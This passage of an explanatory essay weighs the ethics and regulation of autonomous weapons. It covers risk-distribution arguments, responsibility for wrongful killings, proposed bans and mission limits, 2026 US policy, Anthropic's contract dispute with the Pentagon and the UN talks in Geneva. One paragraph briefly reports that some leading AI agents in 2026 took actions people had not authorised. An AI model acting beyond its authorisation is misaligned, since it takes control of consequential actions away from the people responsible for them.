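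| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Reduction at a minority's expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times less safe for everybody else's sake. The last policy is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller say that autonomous weapons could resemble this last policy. The attacker's soldiers would face no risk because they would stay at home, and the enemy's civilians would face less risk than they would from human soldiers. Simpson and Müller require that the risk to these civilians be lower than with an all-human force and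 as low as the technology allows.

This is a better defence than simply counting lives, because one can offer it to each civilian individually. It is also stricter than it first appears, because it compares the risk from all of the force's operations, not from each attack. Suppose human soldiers would carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill civilians in 3% of them, or 30. Machines would do so in only 1% of attacks, but because they are cheap and risk no soldiers' lives, the army would use them to carry out 5,000 attacks and wrongly kill civilians in 50. The army would fail the test even though its machines' error rate is a third of the soldiers'.

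Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a dam that might burst but endangers the villagers below less than the natural floods did. The starting point of this comparison is doubtful, because the council that built the dam did not cause the floods, whereas an attacking army causes the danger that its machines reduce. If the army's war is unjust, civilians can legitimately complain about even a small risk, so the defence works only for an army that is justified in fighting.

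#### The surrendering column again

Each view of who kills leads to a different answer about the surrendering soldiers. The table also includes the view of Michael Robillard, a philosopher whom Skerker and colleagues discuss. He holds that a weapon makes no decisions of its own and only carries out conditional orders its designers gave it earlier.

| View | Who answers for the killings? | Main difficulty |
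|---|---|---|
| Wood | The commander, if he should have foreseen that the weapon might miss the surrender | He may have had no way to test what the makers told him |
| Simpson and Müller | Whichever regulator, engineer or commander fell short; nobody, if all met the standard | Somebody has to set the standard correctly |
| Sparrow in 2007 | Nobody, so armies may not use the weapon | Commanders do seem responsible for unpredictable agents they arm |
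| Skerker and colleagues | The officer who sent it, who would have wronged the soldiers even if they had not surrendered | It treats a careful machine as worse than a crude mine |
| Robillard | The designers | It might make a retired engineer a lawful target |

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests blaming the machine as well. It argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, engineers should build them to interpret blame and respond to it. This might help correct a robot, but the families of the dead soldiers would probably want an answer from a person.

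Simpson and Müller's account fits this case best because it depends on what each person could have known and done. The designers may have known that the weapon confused surrendering troops with advancing ones and kept quiet about it. The commander may have sent it against infantry when its makers had tested it only against tanks. Arkin's design would at least record who had accepted responsibility for the mission. But an operator who accepts responsibility without knowing how often the weapon fails to recognise surrender has only agreed to take the blame for killings he is in no position to prevent.

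## Which decisions to kill could be delegated, and under what limits?

An operator who does not know how often a weapon fails should not launch it. States can prevent such launches by forbidding the weapon or restricting it to conditions in which someone can know what it will do. Proposals for regulating autonomous weapons differ mainly over how often such restrictions would be enough without a ban.

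### Four proposals

The strictest proposal is a ban on all autonomous weapons. In 2009 Asaro, Sparrow and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which soon declared that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Asaro wants a treaty about how people decide to kill, whereas most arms treaties ban a weapon because of what it does to its victims, as the ban on blinding lasers does. His treaty would require a person to make an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake each time anybody used lethal force. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quotes his condition that this person also "be allowed sufficient time to be deliberative", which an officer who approved a name every 20 seconds would not meet.

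Asaro's proposed ban does not rely on any sense of "simple", because he denies that people may delegate even easy decisions to kill. The ban does not answer the objection that a machine might kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Asaro would rather spend the research money on improving human decisions, but the objection still holds if the machine remains better. It is also unclear how far the ban would reach. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider each life in it, so either Asaro's principle condemns much ordinary artillery fire, or he has to explain why one decision can cover everybody in a trench but not every tank on a marked stretch of road.

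The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban less. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricts the rest (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition campaigning for a treaty, takes almost the same position. It would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

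Supporters of this proposal can accept that recognising a military object is sometimes simple enough for a machine but deny that this is true of recognising a lawful human target. The evidence on recognition supports this distinction fairly well, but the moral objections that apply even to accurate machines do not, because a tank has a crew. If a machine wrongs the people it selects, a tank's crew has much the same complaint as soldiers on foot, even though the software was designed to detect vehicles.

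A ban on targeting people might not have covered the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia either, if the drone was looking for a propane tank. Only the restrictions on other weapons could have forbidden that attack. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because the same drone can target vehicles or people depending on its software. Inspectors could not tell a legal drone from an illegal one by looking at it, and an army could convert all its drones with a software update.

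A third option is to allow autonomous weapons only in restricted domains. Sparrow favours a treaty ban, but his list of places where machines can identify targets suggests which domains might qualify. This proposal assumes that targets there are easy to recognise and that civilians are so few that proportionality hardly arises. It does not answer the political objection, since an autonomous submarine can correctly identify an enemy warship and still sink it after a ceasefire. A domain may also become unsuitable, for example if refugees enter a desert that was empty a few days earlier.

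The most permissive proposal would let a commander use an autonomous weapon wherever he can predict the results well enough. Wood's view is close to this, and so is that of Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command. Bradley can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but says people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Here the decision is simple in the sense that the commander can make it beforehand, without seeing the target.

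But a predictable weapon can still do something terrible. Horowitz observes that Israel's Harpy will destroy the radar it detects whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. The commander therefore has to predict what will be around the target as well as what the weapon will do. He also has to decide what counts as predicting "well enough", and if he is short of soldiers he has a strong incentive to overrate his machines. The proposal would be much stronger if somebody outside his chain of command set the standard and checked the evidence. Given the evidence armies have published so far, the proposal would then probably allow little beyond Sparrow's restricted domains.

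### Limits on a mission

All the proposals except a complete ban depend on limits that people set before launch. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended using the permitted weapons only against objects that are military by nature and only in places without civilians, and limiting the duration, area and scale of their use. It also recommended that people supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them in time.

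Limiting the types of target reduces what the machine has to recognise. "Warships of these two classes" is an easier instruction to follow than "enemy vessels". Allowing only objects that are military by nature also excludes ambiguous targets, such as a farmhouse that might contain a headquarters.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of civilians the weapon will encounter. Suppose the hypothetical recogniser that mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles is used on a road that 20 civilian vehicles travel each hour. If its mistakes are independent, it has an 18% chance of mislabelling at least one vehicle in the first hour. Over six hours the chance rises to 70%, even though the error rate is the same. A short mission also gives the political situation less time to change.

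A limit on the number of attacks matters most when many weapons share a fault. Suppose an army launches 50 drones, each carrying four munitions, and their software mistakes a common type of bus for a troop carrier. Without a limit, the drones could make 200 attacks before anyone reviewed the results. If each drone had to wait for a review after its first attack, they could make only 50. That is still far too many, so the army might also launch a few drones first and review their attacks before launching the rest.

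Being able to recall a weapon helps only if somebody notices the mistake quickly. A weapon that can attack every 20 seconds could attack four more times while its supervisor takes 90 seconds to see that the first target was a civilian lorry and send an order to stop. Jamming might also block the order. Designers can make the weapon stop whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy can disable it with a jammer, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

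Devitt proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" setting out what a weapon may do when nobody can supervise it as it acts. Supervision may be impossible because a person has too many machines to follow at once, because the machines act too fast, or because they act so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention. Her model is the advance care directive, in which a patient records what treatment she wants in case she later becomes unable to decide.

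The commander would have to prepare before signing. Devitt suggests using simulations to slow fast systems down, so that officers can work through each decision, and to speed up an undersea patrol that would take weeks. Officers would also work with the system in exercises and trials until they were confident it could identify legitimate targets and accepted that they would answer for its use. Devitt leaves the specific legal and ethical requirements to others, and treats it as an open question whether such systems can be predictable enough.

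This is better than asking an operator to accept responsibility on a screen just before launch, because he would have time to think and investigators could later compare what the weapon did with what he had authorised. But the medical comparison is weak in two ways. A patient gives instructions about her own body, while a commander gives them about people who have had no say. And a doctor can notice that a patient did not foresee the situation she is now in, but nobody can step in when a weapon is out of radio contact. It will follow the commander's instructions even in a situation he did not foresee, unless someone has programmed it to recognise the exception.

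### Three weapons

The limits work very differently for different weapons. The table lists suggested limits for an automatic gun that defends a ship from missiles, a munition that searches for tanks, and a drone that attacks people in a town.

| Limit | Missile defence | Anti-tank munition | Anti-personnel drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Objects with an incoming missile's speed and course | Listed types of armoured vehicle | People aiming weapons at friendly troops |
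| Area | The air around the ship | A stretch of road away from houses | One street |
| Duration | While the crew leave automatic mode on | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| Number of attacks | As many as there are missiles | One | One, followed by a review |
| Recall | An override switch on the ship | Perhaps none after launch | A radio link, which buildings and jamming can cut |
| Fixed in advance | Safe routes for friendly aircraft | A recent check for civilian traffic | Who counts as taking part in the fighting |

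All four proposals would probably allow the missile defence, even Asaro's, because his principle concerns decisions to take human lives and a missile has nobody on board. The greatest danger is to aircraft, so the limit on the type of target matters most. In 2003 the Patriots' criteria for identifying a missile were broad enough to include a British jet.

A complete ban would forbid the anti-tank munition, while the other proposals could allow it on a road like this one. One advantage is its single warhead, which means it cannot attack the crew again if they climb out with their hands up. Its main weakness is that the officer may be unable to stop it after launch. It must therefore operate in a small enough area, and for a short enough time, that what he last saw on the road is still a good guide to what it will encounter there.

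The limits help least with the drone in a town. Nobody can write an instruction that reliably identifies everyone who is taking part in the fighting, and people walk in and out of the street within minutes. An operator could shrink the area to one doorway and the duration to ten seconds, but then he would in effect be choosing the target himself. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An army fighting in a town could use a semi-autonomous drone, with an operator who has time to look, and for now it should probably delegate no more than that. A complete ban, the Red Cross's ban and a rule confining autonomous weapons to restricted domains would all forbid a fully autonomous drone there. The predictability proposal would allow one in principle, but no commander can yet show that he could predict whom it would kill.

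### Munitions, platforms and systems that run operations

Horowitz divides autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems, which helps explain why one rule does not suit them all. He is least worried about munitions. The American AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, uses its own radar after launch to find a target that is usually too far away for the pilot to see. Countries have used it for decades with little objection, and nobody classes it as autonomous. Horowitz thinks an autonomous munition would be ethically much the same as the AMRAAM, because a person still decides to launch it and presumably has enough information.

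That seems right for a munition that strikes within minutes. But Horowitz also imagines cruise missiles that loiter for days, searching for particular people or ships. These are munitions too, yet by the third day the person who launched one would know very little about what surrounded its target. So the category only roughly indicates how much that person has left undecided.

A platform, such as an aircraft or a vehicle, can choose one target after another. Horowitz thinks that an autonomous platform may not be a problem in a confined part of a clear war zone, but that drones patrolling for insurgents would be far riskier. He thinks platforms would put the greatest strain on training, because an officer who does not understand the mission or the machine cannot properly answer for it. Armies could hold commanders responsible for whatever their platforms do, as they generally hold them responsible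 for their units' crimes. This would encourage commanders to use a platform only when they were confident in it, though Horowitz doubts it would be fair to punish a commander for a malfunction. He notes that nobody was held personally accountable when Patriot missiles shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

Horowitz worries most about operational systems. He sees a serious risk that people who let such a system plan a campaign would also leave the moral questions to it. Its plans might surprise the officers who had to carry them out, even if those plans followed logically from its programming. Limits on a mission's area, duration and targets would not contain the system, because it would be setting those limits for everyone else. If several countries used such systems, the systems might also react to one another, a danger Horowitz compares to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading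 helped send American share prices plunging within minutes.

Requiring a person to approve every action would make a ship's missile defence useless, but it would be sensible for software that decides which ships to send into battle. Letting that software act by itself with a person ready to override it, as a missile defence could, would be far too loose.

In 2026 some of the leading AI agents, which are general models that carry out long tasks by themselves, sometimes did things people had not authorised. This evidence applies much more directly to operational systems, which armies may well build from general models and connect to many other tools. It has little bearing on narrow weapon software. An anti-tank munition can hit the wrong vehicle, but its software only classifies images and steers, so it cannot pursue a goal by a route its designers never considered.

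### What American policy requires

American policy comes closest to the predictability proposal. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as the Associated Press quotes it from the Congressional Research Service. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer might exercise this judgement by choosing the area and time and then launching the weapon.

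"Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable" in the laws of war, but other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They do not have to review certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, so the department already treats missile defence as a special case.

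In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also calls for systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Such control is valuable, but it differs from judgement about the use of force, because an officer can exercise it by calling off a drone after it has bombed a bus.

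The armed forces had already revised their targeting doctrine in April, without publishing it. *Bloomberg News* reviewed the text, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

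These statements are compatible because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. But a person who initiates an attack can prevent it by doing nothing, while a person who monitors has to notice a mistake and act before the weapon does. The doctrine acknowledges a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide any.

The department may need those guidelines soon. On 30 September 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the army wants to speed up delivery of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by the 2028 fiscal year. If those vehicles choose their own targets, they will be what Horowitz calls platforms, which depend more than munitions do on the orders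 and training behind them.

### Can a company set the limits?

The AI company Anthropic tried to impose a limit through its contract with the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth said the company had to allow any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. According to the Associated Press, President Trump then tried to bar federal agencies from using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use to sabotage national security systems.

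Anthropic sued, but by 1 October 2026 a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The June memorandum applies the government's position to other suppliers. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, describes this as a ban on vendors "pulling the plug". Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

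The government has a good case against letting a supplier switch off a system in the middle of a battle. Soldiers could die, and the company's directors answer to shareholders rather than voters. The government's case is weaker when a supplier states its conditions before anyone depends on the product. The company may know better than the buyer how its model fails, and a "lawful" use standard allows a lot because the law leaves so much to judgement. But a contract is an unreliable way to limit weapons, because it binds only one customer and one supplier, and the customer can look for another supplier that sets fewer conditions.

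### The talks in Geneva

Supporters of binding rules have put so much effort into the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because a treaty could bind many states at once. The convention already has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so states could add one on autonomous weapons. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles, one of which is that human beings must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Wood and Asaro could both agree with this principle, so it does little to settle which weapons are acceptable.

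The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also gone to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, according to the Red Cross, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

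The convention's members met for a review conference the following month. A group of government experts had already reached consensus on possible elements of an agreement, though not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

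The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference expects the new mandate to help determine which autonomous weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

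Sorting weapons in this way fits the evidence better than a single rule for all of them, but it makes the details important. A ban on weapons "beyond human control" could forbid a great deal if control meant choosing each target, and almost nothing if it meant being able to switch the weapon off. Two years is also a long time at the pace of development in Ukraine. The UN human rights office has warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations may find them increasingly easy to obtain. Such groups would probably ignore a treaty, but they might find the weapons harder to buy if states stopped making them.

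Supporters could give up on consensus and negotiate elsewhere. After talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, a group of states agreed on one outside it in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could be stricter than anything the three opponents would accept in Geneva, but it would not bind them.
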